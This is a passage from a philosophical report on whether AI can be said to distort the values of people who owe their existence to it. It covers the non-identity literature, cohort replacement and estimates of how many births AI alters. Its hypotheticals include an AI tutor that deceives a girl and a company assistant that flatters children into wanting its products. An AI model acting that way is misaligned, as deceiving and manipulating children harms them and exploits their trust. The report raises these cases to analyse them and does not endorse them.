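Suppose a tutor did deceive Mina. She may say that she is glad to be alive and likes her values as they are, and so waives any complaint. Parfit made a similar point about the man who wrote to *The Times* in defence of his teenage mother. In later work he proposed that, when people cannot consent at the time, we should try to treat them only in ways they would afterwards endorse.

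Philosophers in this debate have long discussed people's gladness to exist. In a 1979 paper on the problem of evil, Robert Adams argued that people who are glad of their lives have little self-interested reason to wish away the past evils without which they would not have existed. In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace accepts that loving what is in our lives can commit us to affirming the events that made it possible, but denies that this justifies those events. Velleman says that the teenage mother's child does not waive "his birthright" by being glad to be born. According to Magnusson, Velleman also points out that the lack of an immediate reason to end a life would hardly justify starting it.

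Hurley and Weinberg distinguish two readings of Parfit's appeal to later endorsement. On the first, the child would have chosen a hard life over none. They answer that such a choice is like one made at gunpoint, and that agreeing under such a threat gives up no claim. On the second, the child is only glad, on balance, that his mother acted as she did. They answer that the woman with the improved face may be glad too. Parfit himself thinks the child can be glad to exist and still judge that his mother should have waited. If so, they argue, he can also be glad and still judge that she wronged him.

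The answer about choosing at gunpoint would matter if Mina's existence were part of a bargain. Suppose the matching service had been free to couples who promised to raise any child with the company's assistant, which flatters children into wanting what the company sells. The company might tell Mina that she would not exist without the bargain and would surely have accepted it. But a choice between her values and her life would be a poor basis for consent. Magnusson adds that before conception there was nobody who had an interest in existing or could have accepted the bargain.

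In the original story, Mina is glad to exist and approves of her values. Her gladness to exist gives her a reason not to regret the service that introduced her parents, but it has no bearing on the tutor that deceived her at thirteen. Only her approval of her values could excuse the tutor.

Magnusson describes a case that closely fits this approval, although he uses it to discuss procreation. A cult finds him unconscious and brainwashes him, knowing that he will thank them afterwards. If expecting later consent made an act permissible, the brainwashing would be permissible, and the more thoroughly the cult altered his mind, the stronger its justification would be. He also changes the surgery case so that the patient wakes up and objects on religious grounds. The operation was still permissible, since it was reasonable at the time to expect his consent. Magnusson infers that later consent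 does not justify the operation in the ordinary case either.

Mina's approval can still count. Suppose she learns exactly what the tutor did, spends a year among people who put neighbours first, and still prefers her own ranking for reasons she can state. The company still wronged her, just as the plastic surgeon wronged a woman who likes her new face. But it is no longer clear that her values are distorted, because she now holds them for reasons she has checked, much as the prisoner in Harman's example does. The tutor may also have shaped the judgment she used to check them, but this doubt is weaker if she has since changed her mind about other things the tutor taught her.

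### Heyd and Boonin

Some philosophers think that non-identity cases contain no wrong to explain. David Heyd holds that comparing a life with never existing makes no sense, because non-existence has no value in itself and there is nobody to whom we could attribute such a value. Meyer and Roser quote this reason and agree that the comparison makes no sense. Heyd concludes that bringing someone into existence cannot wrong that person, even if the life is terrible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doesn't call such choices permissible either, but puts them in a separate category he calls "genethical". Boonin's view covers only lives that are no worse than no life at all, and he says that the choices that lead to them are not morally wrong.

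Heyd also doubts that we can owe duties to people whose identity depends on what we decide. Magnusson answers that Smith had his right against discrimination as a citizen, and any other citizen in his place would have had it too. Magnusson borrows a case from Joel Feinberg, in which a criminal hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets it to explode in six years. The five-year-olds it kills did not exist when he planted it, but he had a duty not to plant it because of the rights they would have. Feinberg's children, however, would have existed without the bomb. To cover children who exist only because of the act, Magnusson must also claim that anyone we create will have such rights once they exist.

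Boonin argues that his conclusion feels wrong because people with low wellbeing have usually lost something, and we find it hard to keep in mind that the people in non-identity cases have not. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that philosophers have kept this distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still think Depletion is wrong.

His explanation is more convincing for values. Suppose that no tutor deceived Mina, that her parents and teachers were honest with her, and that she puts success first because she is like her father, whom her mother met through the matching service. Someone who hears that AI distorted her values will probably picture a girl who once cared about her neighbours and then stopped. Ken may have lost something like that, but Mina never had it. Once we remember this, there is little reason left to think that anyone wronged her, and unlike the victims of Depletion,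 she is not suffering. In this version of her story, Heyd and Boonin seem to be right.

Their view doesn't excuse the tutor in the other version, because the people who installed it were not deciding whether she would exist. Heyd also accepts that a choice that creates new people can wrong those who would have existed anyway. Ken is one of them. If people like Mina leave him alone in his old age, he can complain about the loneliness even if AI distorted nobody's values.

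## 2009 to 2024: claims about a whole society

Historians say that printing changed what Europeans cared about, and people don't usually object that hardly anyone alive in 1700 would have been born without it. If that claim can be true of Europe, then "AI changed the values of Ken's country" may also be true, even though Mina would not have been born without AI and so there is nothing she would have valued.

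### What a trial compares

We can learn what something did by comparing different people, as in medical trials. Suppose doctors toss a coin for each of 2,000 patients, giving a new drug to those who get heads and a dummy pill to the others. A year later, average blood pressure is ten points lower among the patients on the drug. The doctors can conclude that the drug lowered it by about ten points, even though no patient was in both groups.

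But a coin toss assigned the patients, so the two groups were much alike beforehand, and the average blood pressure on the dummy pill is roughly what the treated group's average would have been without the drug. Each treated patient would have had some blood pressure without it, so the trial estimates a same-person comparison, averaged over many people. A trial can't do this for Mina, who has no values in the no-AI society to estimate.

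A trial that assigns villages at random comes closer to what the critic needs. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 200 villages, set up a matching service in those that get heads, and survey every adult in all 200 villages forty years later. Many adults in the villages with the service would never have existed without it. If they care less about their neighbours, on average, than adults elsewhere, the researchers can still say that the service lowered the average. Their claim is about villages, each of which would have had some average without the service, whoever lived there. The villages without the service show roughly what that average would have been.

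On this reading, "AI changed the country's values" requires that the country exist and have a population in both histories, and that AI cause the two populations' values to differ. The populations need not have any members in common. Herstein draws a similar distinction about harm. If "Native Americans" means whoever belongs to the group, historic crimes may have left Native Americans worse off than they would have been, but it doesn't follow that those crimes made any particular Native American alive today worse off.

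Nobody can randomly assign countries to have AI or not and then rerun the century, so the average for the no-AI society will always be an estimate. This is ordinary ignorance, as in Ken's case, and better evidence can reduce it.

### Changed minds and replaced people

A survey average can fall because people think differently or because different people answer. Suppose a survey in 2060 asks people in Ken's country how much weight they give to duties to neighbours, from 0 to 10. The critic regrets a low score on this survey, unlike on the earlier one about success. The figures are invented.

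| | Share of the population | Average without AI | Average with AI | Part of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared people | 60% | 6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Everyone else | 40% | 7 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Whole population | 100% | 6.4 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The 7 is the score of people like Ada, who live only in the society without AI, and the 4 is the score of people like Mina. AI lowered the country's average by 1.8 points. Changed minds account for 0.6 of this, because 60 per cent of the population score one point lower than they would have without AI. The other 1.2 points come from the difference between people like Ada and the people like Mina who replaced them, so nobody's own score fell from 7 to 4.

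A critic can therefore correctly say that AI lowered the country's average by 1.8 points, but not that it made people care 1.8 points less. Among people who would have existed with or without AI, the fall is only one point. The rest of the population would not have existed without AI, so AI did not make them care less.

Sociologists had a practical reason to distinguish people changing their minds from changes in who makes up the population, because opinions shift over decades, during which some people die and others grow up. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (first published in 1965), starts from the fact that a society outlives its members. New cohorts, groups of people born at about the same time, arrive every year through what he calls "demographic metabolism". Because each cohort has had its own schooling, companions and historical experience, a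 country's opinions can change a great deal even if no citizen changes their mind.

Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, gives a formula for the split. Let each group $g$ in a population have a share $s_g$ and an average score $y_g$ at the start, and $s'_g$ and $y'_g$ at the end. The change in the overall average is the sum of three terms:

$$W=\sum_{\text{stay}} s_g\,(y'_g-y_g)$$

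$$C=\sum_{\text{stay}} (s'_g-s_g)\,y_g+\sum_{\text{enter}} s'_g y'_g-\sum_{\text{leave}} s_g y_g$$

$$R=\sum_{\text{stay}} (s'_g-s_g)(y'_g-y_g)$$

$W$ is the change within groups that are present throughout, $C$ is the change in who makes up the population, and $R$ is the interaction between the two. Keskintürk compares cohorts at two dates. This report adapts the comparison to two histories at one date, where the shared people stay, the Minas enter and the Adas leave. With the figures in the table, $W$ is $0.6 \times (5-6) = -0.6$, $C$ is $0.4 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 7 = -1.2$, and $R$ is zero.

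The last term matters once AI has changed the size of the population. Suppose that 50 million people live in the no-AI society, 60 million live in the actual one, and 30 million live in both. The shared people then make up 60 per cent of the no-AI population and half of the actual one. With the same average scores, the country's average falls from 6.4 to 4.5, and the formula gives $W=-0.6$, $C=-1.4$ and $R=+0.1$. If we weighted the shared people's change by their share of the actual population, changed minds would account for 0.5 of the fall instead of 0.6. So the split depends slightly on which society we start from, here by a tenth of a point.

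"Shared people" must also be alive in both histories on the day of the survey. A man born in 1980 may reach 2060 only because of a drug that researchers found with AI. He exists in both histories, and it makes sense to ask what he valued at sixty in each, but in the no-AI society he is dead by 2060 and has no score to compare. He therefore counts with the replaced people, although he is not AI-dependent.

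Both parts of the split are easy to misread. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, point out that an average change depends on how many people changed, how much they changed, and how far rises and falls cancelled out. The shared people's fall from 6 to 5 could mean that everyone dropped by one point, that one person in five dropped by five points, or that two thirds dropped by three and the rest rose by three. Keskintürk and colleagues conclude from simulations and case studies that researchers can narrow down these possibilities, but need very narrow conditions to tell reliably which individuals changed. Even if we knew exactly how many people changed their minds, we could not conclude that AI changed Ken's.

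Mina's generation grew up with AI, and much of the gap between 7 and 4 may come from that, so the 1.2 points for replaced people don't mean that AI caused innately more selfish people to be born. If the people in the lower row had grown up with as little AI as possible from conception, they might have averaged 5.5. On the comparison based on Boxill's argument about later wrongs, AI would then have lowered their scores by 1.5 points, which accounts for 0.6 of the country's 1.8-point difference. But the baseline for this comparison is a society in which AI has already brought their parents together and influenced the people around them.

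### How often adults change their minds

The size of each part would depend on how readily people abandon values they already hold. Evidence from earlier changes in values is mixed. Davis, in *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, compared a 1954 survey with others from 1972 and 1973, and attributed part of the rise in Americans' tolerance of Communists and atheists to younger cohorts replacing older ones.

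Keskintürk's example is support for laws against interracial marriage in the United States, which fell from about 37 per cent in the early 1970s to about 12 per cent in the late 1990s. Between the early and the late 1970s it fell by 4.5 points, 2.4 from changes within cohorts and 1.8 from changes in the population's mix of cohorts. Over the next five years it fell by another 4.7 points, nearly all from the changing mix of cohorts.

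Surveys that return to the same people, known as panels, give a closer view. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the American General Social Survey, which interviewed three samples of adults between 2006 and 2014. Each sample answered three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey reasoned that if adults have settled views and merely waver around them, an answer from four years ago should predict today's answer as well as one from two years ago. If people change their minds and stay changed, the more recent answer should be the better guide. They therefore estimated

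$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\varphi\beta\,y_2+(1-\varphi)\beta\,y_1,$$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's answers in order and $\beta$ measures how predictable people are overall. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 means that the two earlier answers are equally informative, and a $\varphi$ near 1 means that only the later one counts.

One question was whether the law should allow an abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only been wavering, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview. But 147 did, so only about 18 people, fewer than one in a hundred, show signs of a lasting change.

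Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and on most questions fewer than 1 per cent of people seem to have changed their views permanently. Views on gay rights were an exception, and leading politicians were publicly revising theirs in those years. On some questions, people under thirty changed more than older people.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then analysed the same data with a method that uses all three answers more fully. Counting each question in each sample as a separate case, they found that settled views fitted the data better in 71 per cent of 536 cases and lasting change in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars showed lasting change in all three samples.

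If these results carry over to AI, most people who were already adults when assistants arrived will keep most of their opinions. But the 2020 method doesn't detect a shift that moves everyone the same way at once. If AI lowered every adult's score by a point between two interviews, $\varphi$ would stay at 0.5. Such shifts seem to have been uncommon between 2006 and 2014, since a model with no lasting individual change and no change in the average fitted 83 per cent of Vaisey and Kiley's cases acceptably. A few assistants that most of a country consults every day could well produce one, and nothing like them existed in those years.

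Others doubt that adults are so settled. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, observes that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while longer panels increasingly show people changing after major life transitions. Kratz (2025) found in a long-running German panel that attitudes to immigration polarise both across cohorts and as people grow older, and adds that the difference between cohorts can hide the change with age. PsyPost's *The gender gap in politics* reports a study of men's and women's political opinions in which events that moved everybody together explained much more than generational differences did.

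Four years is short beside the thirty-five that Ken spends with AI assistants. If 1 per cent of adults, different people each time, changed their minds for good every two years, simple multiplication gives about 17 per cent by the time he is seventy, though real rates would vary. The panel studies are evidence that AI has not already remade most adults' values, but they can't rule out a large effect over a lifetime.

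Sociologists also mean something different by replacement from what the critic has to mean, which can cause mistakes when this work is applied to AI. Imagine that a boy conceived in 2015, whose parents would also have conceived him without AI, talks to chatbots from the age of eight. When he answers surveys as an adult, a sociologist will count his unusual opinions under cohort replacement, since he has taken the place of somebody who died. But he is one of the shared people, and he would have held other opinions without AI. In the comparison between the two histories, his difference therefore counts as a changed mind, even though he never held those other opinions.

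If people form most of their lasting values early, AI will have its main effect on those who grow up with it. At first, most of them would have existed without AI, so the effect counts as a change in their values. As more of each new cohort consists of people who would not have existed without AI, the same effect increasingly counts as the replacement of some people by others. A critic who measured only changes in people's values would then see AI's influence shrink over the decades, even though AI was shaping children exactly as before.

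The evidence about those childhoods may also be poor. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. For 54.7 per cent of the variance associated with time, an author's year of birth was a better explanation than the book's year of publication. Underwood and colleagues infer that the early experiences that form a cohort are pivotal but leave few traces in the historical record. A company's servers may still hold what a chatbot said to a six-year-old in 2033, but there will probably be no record of how her friends reacted to it.

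### Is it the same country?

The village trial worked because each village was the same village with or without the service. A critic who says that AI changed the values of Ken's country assumes that the country would also be the same country with or without AI.

This assumption is easy to defend over short periods. Butt (2006), in *Nations, Overlapping Generations and Historic Injustice*, treats nations as bodies that persist through time, and thinks any plausible definition must do so. He uses Peter French's idea of a "conglomerate collectivity", an organisation that stays the same while its members come and go. Because generations overlap, a nation keeps about 95 per cent of its members from one year to the next, on Butt's illustrative figure. He then imagines a plague that kills everyone over eighteen. Six months later the nation consists only of people who have come of age since, and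 it might then be unfair to hold the dead adults' decisions against it.

Butt discusses a single history, in which a nation owes something for what it did earlier. Comparing two histories requires a further step, which this report adds. By 2200 the two versions of Ken's country may have no members in common, but overlapping generations, never interrupted by a plague, connect each version to the same citizens of 2015. Those citizens make both versions continuations of one country, much as Ken's first decades make both lives his.

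The link can fail for political reasons. Without AI, Ken's country might have merged with its neighbour in 2045. A critic could then compare the people living in the same territory, but could no longer speak of what the country would have valued.

### Harm through belonging

Even if AI made the country worse, it doesn't follow that anyone in it has a complaint. Herstein thinks only the interests of individual people matter in themselves. If harm to a group is bad for none of its members, he sees no moral ground for repairing it. In his 2009 paper, he therefore looks for a way that harm to a group can harm members who would not have existed without the wrong.

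Herstein finds it in what he calls constitutive harm. Belonging to a people or a religion often helps make people who they are, so what happens to the group reflects on its members whether or not they had any part in it. His example is the shame that many Germans born after 1945 feel about the Holocaust, and the sorrow that many Jews of the same age feel. He argues that if historic wrongs still damage a community, this is likewise bad for everyone whose identity depends on belonging to it.

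Herstein argues that constitutive harm can't be balanced against a person's other interests, including the interest in being alive. If he is right, a person can exist only because of a historic wrong and still suffer constitutive harm from it.

Herstein does not discuss AI, but the argument would apply to it as follows. The people of Ken's country were once proud of how they looked after one another, and AI has worn that tradition away. Mina belongs to the country and it has helped make her who she is, so the loss is bad for her, even though she would not exist without AI.

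This requires that the country has lost something of value, and who may judge that is as disputed here as it was for the two populations. It also depends on what Mina is attached to. A German born in 1960 knows about the Holocaust and lives among people who treat it as part of being German. If Mina's schoolbooks and friends all describe a nation of ambitious people, the old neighbourliness may be no more a part of her than the customs of a foreign country. Herstein would answer that people don't always choose what their membership involves. Even so, something in the society around her has to maintain her connection to the tradition. Ken's position is stronger, because he grew up with it.

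If the argument succeeds for both of them, it establishes a harm but leaves open whether there was also a distortion. A woman can suffer because her community's language is dying, whether or not her own values have been distorted.

### Communities that AI created or remade

Heyd, in *Group Non-Identity and Historical Justice* (2024), argues that moving from individuals to groups doesn't escape the problem. Some groups exist only because of the wrong for which they now claim compensation. His most obvious example is African Americans, who would not exist as a people without the slave trade, and he compares their claim with an individual's claim that it was wrong to create him. Other groups existed before the wrong, but over a long time they change their narrative identity, roughly the story by which their members understand who they are. Today's members are attached to the group as it now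 defines itself, not as it was when the wrong took place.

An invented community illustrates his objection about created groups. In 2031 some lonely people who confide in the same chatbot begin to meet, and they call themselves the Lanterns. By 2060 they number 200,000, with their own songs and holidays and a firm belief that nobody should depend on relatives. We can't test the claim that AI distorted the Lanterns' values by asking what the Lanterns would have valued without it, because the society without AI has no Lanterns. That society may well contain many of the same people, scattered and lonely, so we can still compare each founder's values in the two histories, though not the community's.

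The objection is strongest against complaints about whatever created the group. But if the company secretly altered the chatbot in 2040 to make the Lanterns quarrel with outsiders, the community already existed and would have continued without the alteration, so Boxill's reply for children who were already conceived works for the group too.

Ken's country existed long before AI, so only the point about narrative identity threatens the complaint that AI changed its values. In 2015 its people told a story about a flood after which neighbours rebuilt one another's houses. By 2200 schoolchildren learn instead about inventors who left home with nothing. If a country's identity depends on its story, then AI replaced one country with another, and the critic cannot say that AI changed the country's values. The complaint would then be weaker the more completely AI had changed the values, since a thorough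 enough change would leave no country that had undergone it.

That is hard to accept, and the word "identity" may have two meanings here. A man who converts to a new religion at forty may say that he is a different person, yet he still owns his house and owes his debts. The country with the new story likewise keeps its borders and treaties, and it would still have to repay a loan from 2014. This ordinary continuity is enough for the claim that AI lowered the country's average by 1.8 points, as it would be for the same claim about a village.

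Heyd's point counts against applying constitutive harm to the citizens of 2200. That kind of harm requires that their membership in the community that suffered the loss makes them who they are, but the community with the new story formed them. In 2060 the two stories still overlap, and Ken can tell Mina about the flood.

### When no member has a complaint

If everyone in Ken's country in 2200 is an AI-dependent person whose life goes well and who doesn't miss the old tradition, could the country still have a complaint that none of its people has?

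Herstein's answer is no. He allows that somebody might call harming a group wrong for reasons unconnected with anyone's wellbeing, but he thinks that people who ask for repair must still show that the wrong harmed them. He notes that Charles Taylor, by contrast, holds that some social goods have value independent of individuals' wellbeing. If neighbourliness is one of them, its disappearance could be a loss in 2200 even though it is a loss to nobody. That supports saying that something bad happened, but it doesn't yet show that the country was wronged, since a thing can be valuable without having claims.

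Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, tries to keep the attractive parts of both positions. Lyon agrees that only individual people matter in the end, but argues that we must often judge and act with groups in mind, because what happens to a group now affects the lives of its later members, whoever they turn out to be. For example, when women in some countries changed the roles open to them at home and at work in the twentieth century, they also changed conditions for girls not yet born.

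This gives a government in 2026 a good reason to ask how AI tutors will affect relations between girls and boys, or between the children of rich and poor families, even without knowing which children there will be. But Lyon's reason for caring about groups is what individuals will go through in the future. That reason doesn't give the country of 2200 grounds to complain about the past if its people are doing well.

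It also matters which collections of people count as groups. Lyon imagines a society in which people with surnames from A to M earn more than people with surnames from N to Z by coincidence. In *A troubled inheritance*, Garner and Godman (2024) remark that discussions of historical injustice concern crimes by some groups against others, such as the displacement of the Sámi by representatives of the Nordic states, and that not all groups seem to matter to us. The AI-dependent people of Ken's country look more like the people with surnames from N to Z than like the Sámi. They have a cause in common, but most of them will never know that they belong to the category, and they share no institutions that could represent them.

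The best case for a wrong to the group itself involves things a nation owns. Butt imagines that one nation's rulers stole a work of art from another nation two hundred years ago and hid it. Somebody finds it this year, and the government refuses to return it. That refusal is a new injustice to the other nation, and its citizens can demand the work because it belongs to them together, even if all of them owe their existence to the theft. A company that copied a country's archive of folk songs and then deleted the original might be in a similar position.

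A country's values, however, are what its people care about, so a company can't return the old values to the citizens of 2200 except by changing those citizens' minds. But a country can own a decision. Suppose that in 2030 the parliament of Ken's country bans AI tutors that train children to compete, and a company evades the ban for twenty years. The state can sue in 2050 on behalf of the public, and the company would not get far by arguing that half the pupils would never have been born without AI. An individualist will say that the state's case rests on the citizens who made the law and the children it was meant to protect. Someone who thinks that groups have claims of their own will say that the company also wronged the country. They would agree about the lawsuit, and neither would need to know what the no-AI society valued.

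## 2019 to 2026: how far AI changes who meets, who is born and who holds which roles

The survey of Ken's country used an invented figure of 40 per cent for the share of respondents in 2060 who would not exist without AI. The real share depends on how small a disturbance to a couple's life can change which child they have, and on how many couples' lives AI disturbs.

### A few milliseconds

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that almost everything we do changes who is born. The paper's argument is unconnected with AI. The claim is their main reason for believing that almost everything we do ends up harming somebody. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to let harm happen, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who thinks so should therefore do as little as possible, a conclusion they regard as absurd.

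A drive to the supermarket puts one more car on the road, which slows some drivers by a moment and lets others through a light they would have missed. Some of those drivers will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and MacAskill and Mogensen think that a shift of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of them fertilises the egg. The resulting child will grow up to drive and have children too, so the trip changes more and more conceptions over time.

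An AI assistant can change a person's day far more than a passing car does. If it spends ten seconds drafting a letter that would have taken its user twenty minutes, she may go to bed at a different time, and she also slightly changes the day of everyone she deals with.

The claim that milliseconds affect which sperm fertilises the egg rests on the number of sperm, because nobody can rerun a conception to test it. MacAskill himself speaks of a tenth of a second in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2020). The difference hardly matters for AI, which can shift people's evenings by minutes. A more serious doubt concerns identity, because only the bold version of Parfit's Time-Dependence Claim implies that a child from the same egg and a different sperm is a different person.

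The same disturbances change who dies. According to Wiblin and Harris, about 1.3 per cent of people die in car crashes, and whether a crash happens can depend on a driver reaching a junction a second earlier or later. Some of Ken's friends may therefore be alive in 2060 in only one of the two histories, even though they were conceived long before anyone used a chatbot.

Even if AI changed the identity of every person born, the averages might stay much the same. In a footnote, MacAskill and Mogensen dismiss chaos theory as a distraction from their argument, partly because chaotic systems are disordered at small scales but ordered at large ones. If AI only changes which sperm reaches which egg, the children born should on average be much like those who would otherwise have been born. That change alone would therefore explain hardly any of the gap between 4 and 7 in the invented survey.

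### How many disturbed days change one child

In the footnote that supports their supermarket example, MacAskill and Mogensen assume that people have one child each on average. They conclude that an act which affects 700,000 days has probably altered a conception. The days are added up across people, so a traffic jam that delays 10,000 people affects 10,000 days. MacAskill and Mogensen don't derive the 700,000 figure, and it is hard to reconcile with their assumption. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73.8 years, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). At one child per person, that means one child for roughly every 27,000 days lived, and 700,000 days is about twenty-six lifetimes.

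The explanation may be a slip. In the interview, MacAskill says he thinks a life lasts 70,000 days, or about 190 years, and the figure in the footnote is ten times that. The written introduction to the interview uses 30,000 days and two children, and sets the threshold at 7,500 days. The philosophers may also have wanted a generous margin, since their argument needs only a significant risk that a drive changes who is born.

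Even 27,000 disturbed days per altered conception is too high, because a disturbance to either parent is enough. On the footnote's assumption, about one disturbed day in 13,500 should alter a conception.

Current births give a similar answer. The regional populations and birth rates in INED's *All countries* (2026) imply about 127.5 million births this year in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, and North America and Oceania add roughly 5 million. That makes about 132 million a year, or 360,000 a day. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a July population of 8.3 billion, so on any one day about one person in 11,500 conceives a child who will be born. An act that disturbed 700,000 days of people's lives would alter about sixty conceptions.

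On the bold claim, counting parents gives a much higher estimate of altered conceptions than dividing the number of AI users by 700,000. If a billion people use AI on a given day, the division gives about 1,400, which looks negligible against 360,000 births. But a billion people are 12 per cent of the world's population. If users had children only with other users, and at the average rate, they would account for 12 per cent of conceptions, or about 43,000 a day. If people paired up without regard to AI use, the figure would be about 23 per cent, or about 81,000, because only one parent would need to be a user. Nearly all of these would be different children on the bold claim, since hardly any user's evening would have had the same timing to the millisecond without AI.

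The disturbance probably lasts longer than a day. MacAskill and Mogensen think it plausible that a slightly changed day changes the days after it, perhaps for the rest of a person's life. If so, a man who used a chatbot only once, in 2023, would have a different child in 2030 than if he had never used it, and so might the colleagues whose mornings he changed. AI would then already affect which children nearly all of its users conceive, and before long it would do the same for most other people.

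### Everyone conceived since late 2022

The bold claim therefore gives an upper limit, since on that claim we can count everyone conceived since AI came into wide use as AI-dependent. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and children conceived after that began to be born in late August 2023. At 132 million births a year, about 430 million of them had been born by December 2026. Allowing for early deaths, they are about 5 per cent of people now alive.

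A critic may prefer an earlier date. The dating site eHarmony, which matches couples by questionnaire, opened in 2000, and Facebook began to order its news feed by popularity in 2009. Whether such software counts as AI is partly a matter of definition, but the definition greatly affects how many meetings, births and appointments count as changed by AI.

| Start date | Share of all people, December 2026 | Share of adults, December 2026 | Half of all people by about | Half of adults by about |
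|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (late 2022) | 5% | 0% | 2063 | 2073 |
| Ranked social feeds (2009) | 26% | 0% | 2047 | 2058 |
| Matching by questionnaire (2000) | 40% | 16% | 2035 | 2047 |

These are this report's own rough calculations. They assume that births stay at 132 million a year, after averaging about 140 million between 2000 and 2020, and that 4 to 8 per cent of those born die before the date in question. Population growth follows the United Nations projections, which StatisticsTimes summarises as 9 billion people by 2037 and 10 billion around 2058. United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

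Fewer births would delay the date when people conceived since late 2022 become the majority. АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes research by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the world population to peak at only about 9 billion, around 2056. If births averaged 100 million a year, the date would be about 2070 instead of 2063.

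About 9 per cent of Africans were conceived after late 2022, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of Europeans, because the birth rate is 30 per thousand in Africa and 8.3 in Europe, according to INED. AI is used more in rich countries, where birth rates are lower, so the world figures probably overstate how many people owe their existence to it so far.

Nobody conceived after late 2022 will turn eighteen before late August 2041. If the two histories split when chatbots arrived, every adult alive before that date also exists in the no-AI society, unless they have died there. So until then, any shift AI causes in the values of the world's adults will consist almost entirely of people changing their minds. By 2060, when Ken is seventy, people conceived since late 2022 will be about 46 per cent of the world's population and 31 per cent of its adults, so the invented figure of 40 per cent was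 not far off as an upper limit. For a critic who dates the split to 2000, the difficulty already exists. The 16 per cent of adults in the bottom row are in their mid-twenties or younger, and on the bold claim, a complaint that software distorted their values has the same problem as Mina's.

### When only a new partner or a new month counts

On the cautious claim, we can be certain that AI led to a different child only if it changed who the parents are or moved the conception by a month or more. Far fewer people are AI-dependent by this test, but their number grows faster than one might expect because their children are AI-dependent too.

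A simple model, which is this report's own, shows how fast. Suppose that in each generation AI changes the partner or the month for a fraction $f$ of conceptions, and that people pair up without regard to whether they would have existed without AI. A child is then one of the shared people only if both parents are and AI has not intervened between them. If $s_n$ is the share of shared people in the $n$th generation born after AI arrives, and $s_0 = 1$, then

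$$s_n = (1-f)\,s_{n-1}^2 = (1-f)^{2^n-1}.$$

If AI intervenes in one conception in ten, shared people make up 90 per cent of the first generation, 73 per cent of the second, 48 per cent of the third, 21 per cent of the fourth and 4 per cent of the fifth. At 28 years per generation, the fifth generation will be born from about 2135.

If AI directly changes only one conception in a hundred in each generation, 93 per cent of the third generation would also have existed without AI, but only 53 per cent of the sixth and 8 per cent of the eighth. Making AI's influence ten times weaker delays the replacement by only three or four generations. Parfit guessed that a large policy would replace everyone within one or two centuries, and MacAskill suggests that a single car journey could do so in about a hundred years. The model makes guesses of that order reasonable, though MacAskill relies on the bold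 claim. People mostly have children with others from their own country and social class, which would slow the process in groups that AI hardly affects.

What we need, then, is an estimate of $f$, and the obvious place to look is in how couples meet.

### Matchmaking by software

Tokyo's city government runs a dating service, Tokyo Enmusubi, which uses AI to suggest partners. According to official figures in The Star's *'Appy marriages* (2026), the service opened in September 2024 and had 16,000 registered members by 30 June 2026, out of about 36,000 applicants. By then 265 couples who met through it had married and 760 were in serious relationships, though the 760 may include the married couples.

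According to SoraNews24, the AI matches members using tests of their personal values. Applicants must prove that they are single, disclose their income, pass an online interview and pay 11,000 yen. Each suggested partner comes with a three-stage compatibility rating. One member, whose girlfriend had a perfect rating, told the government that a high rating encourages people who are unsure whether to meet someone. The software can therefore influence whether a couple meets both by suggesting the match and by rating it highly.

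These figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the service raises the number of marriages. In a 2021 city survey of 3,267 residents, 67 per cent hoped to marry, and 69.3 per cent of those had not taken any step towards finding someone. Without the service, some of the 265 couples might have stayed single and others might have married someone else. Which of these would have happened matters a great deal to the city but less to the non-identity problem. In either case, a couple's child would almost certainly not have existed, because the same two people were unlikely to meet by chance in a city of some 14 million.

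Even if each of the 265 couples has a child, however, those children will equal only about four in ten thousand of the 671,236 babies born to Japanese nationals in 2025. If this were AI's only effect, and $f$ stayed at 0.0004, replacing half the population in the model would take about eleven generations, or three centuries.

Ordinary dating sites and apps reach many more people. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and two colleagues found that 39 per cent of heterosexual couples in the United States who met in 2017 had met online, the most common way to meet. Most big dating services use software to decide which profiles a person sees first. If we count all such software as AI and assume that these couples would not have met without it, $f$ is close to 0.4 and only about 3 per cent of the third generation are shared people. But the survey did not record how the software had ordered the profiles,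 and some of these couples might have met on a site that listed everyone alphabetically.

In September 2026, Singapore's government began testing a dating service that shows how hard it is to decide which meetings to attribute to AI. *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers* (Ang, 2026) describes the service, FirstDate, which is open to public officers aged 21 to 35. They fill in a questionnaire about their interests, habits, values and preferences, and can receive one match per round. Both people have three days to accept, and they see each other's contact details only if both do.

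FirstDate chooses pairs with the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which dates from 1962, rather than with machine learning. In the textbook version, every man asks the woman he ranks highest, and every woman provisionally keeps the best offer she receives and turns down the rest. The rejected men then ask their next choices, and this repeats until every man is matched or has no one left to ask. The result is stable, meaning that no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned partners (Sataua, 2026, *Singapore is using a Nobel-winning matching formula to help young government workers*).

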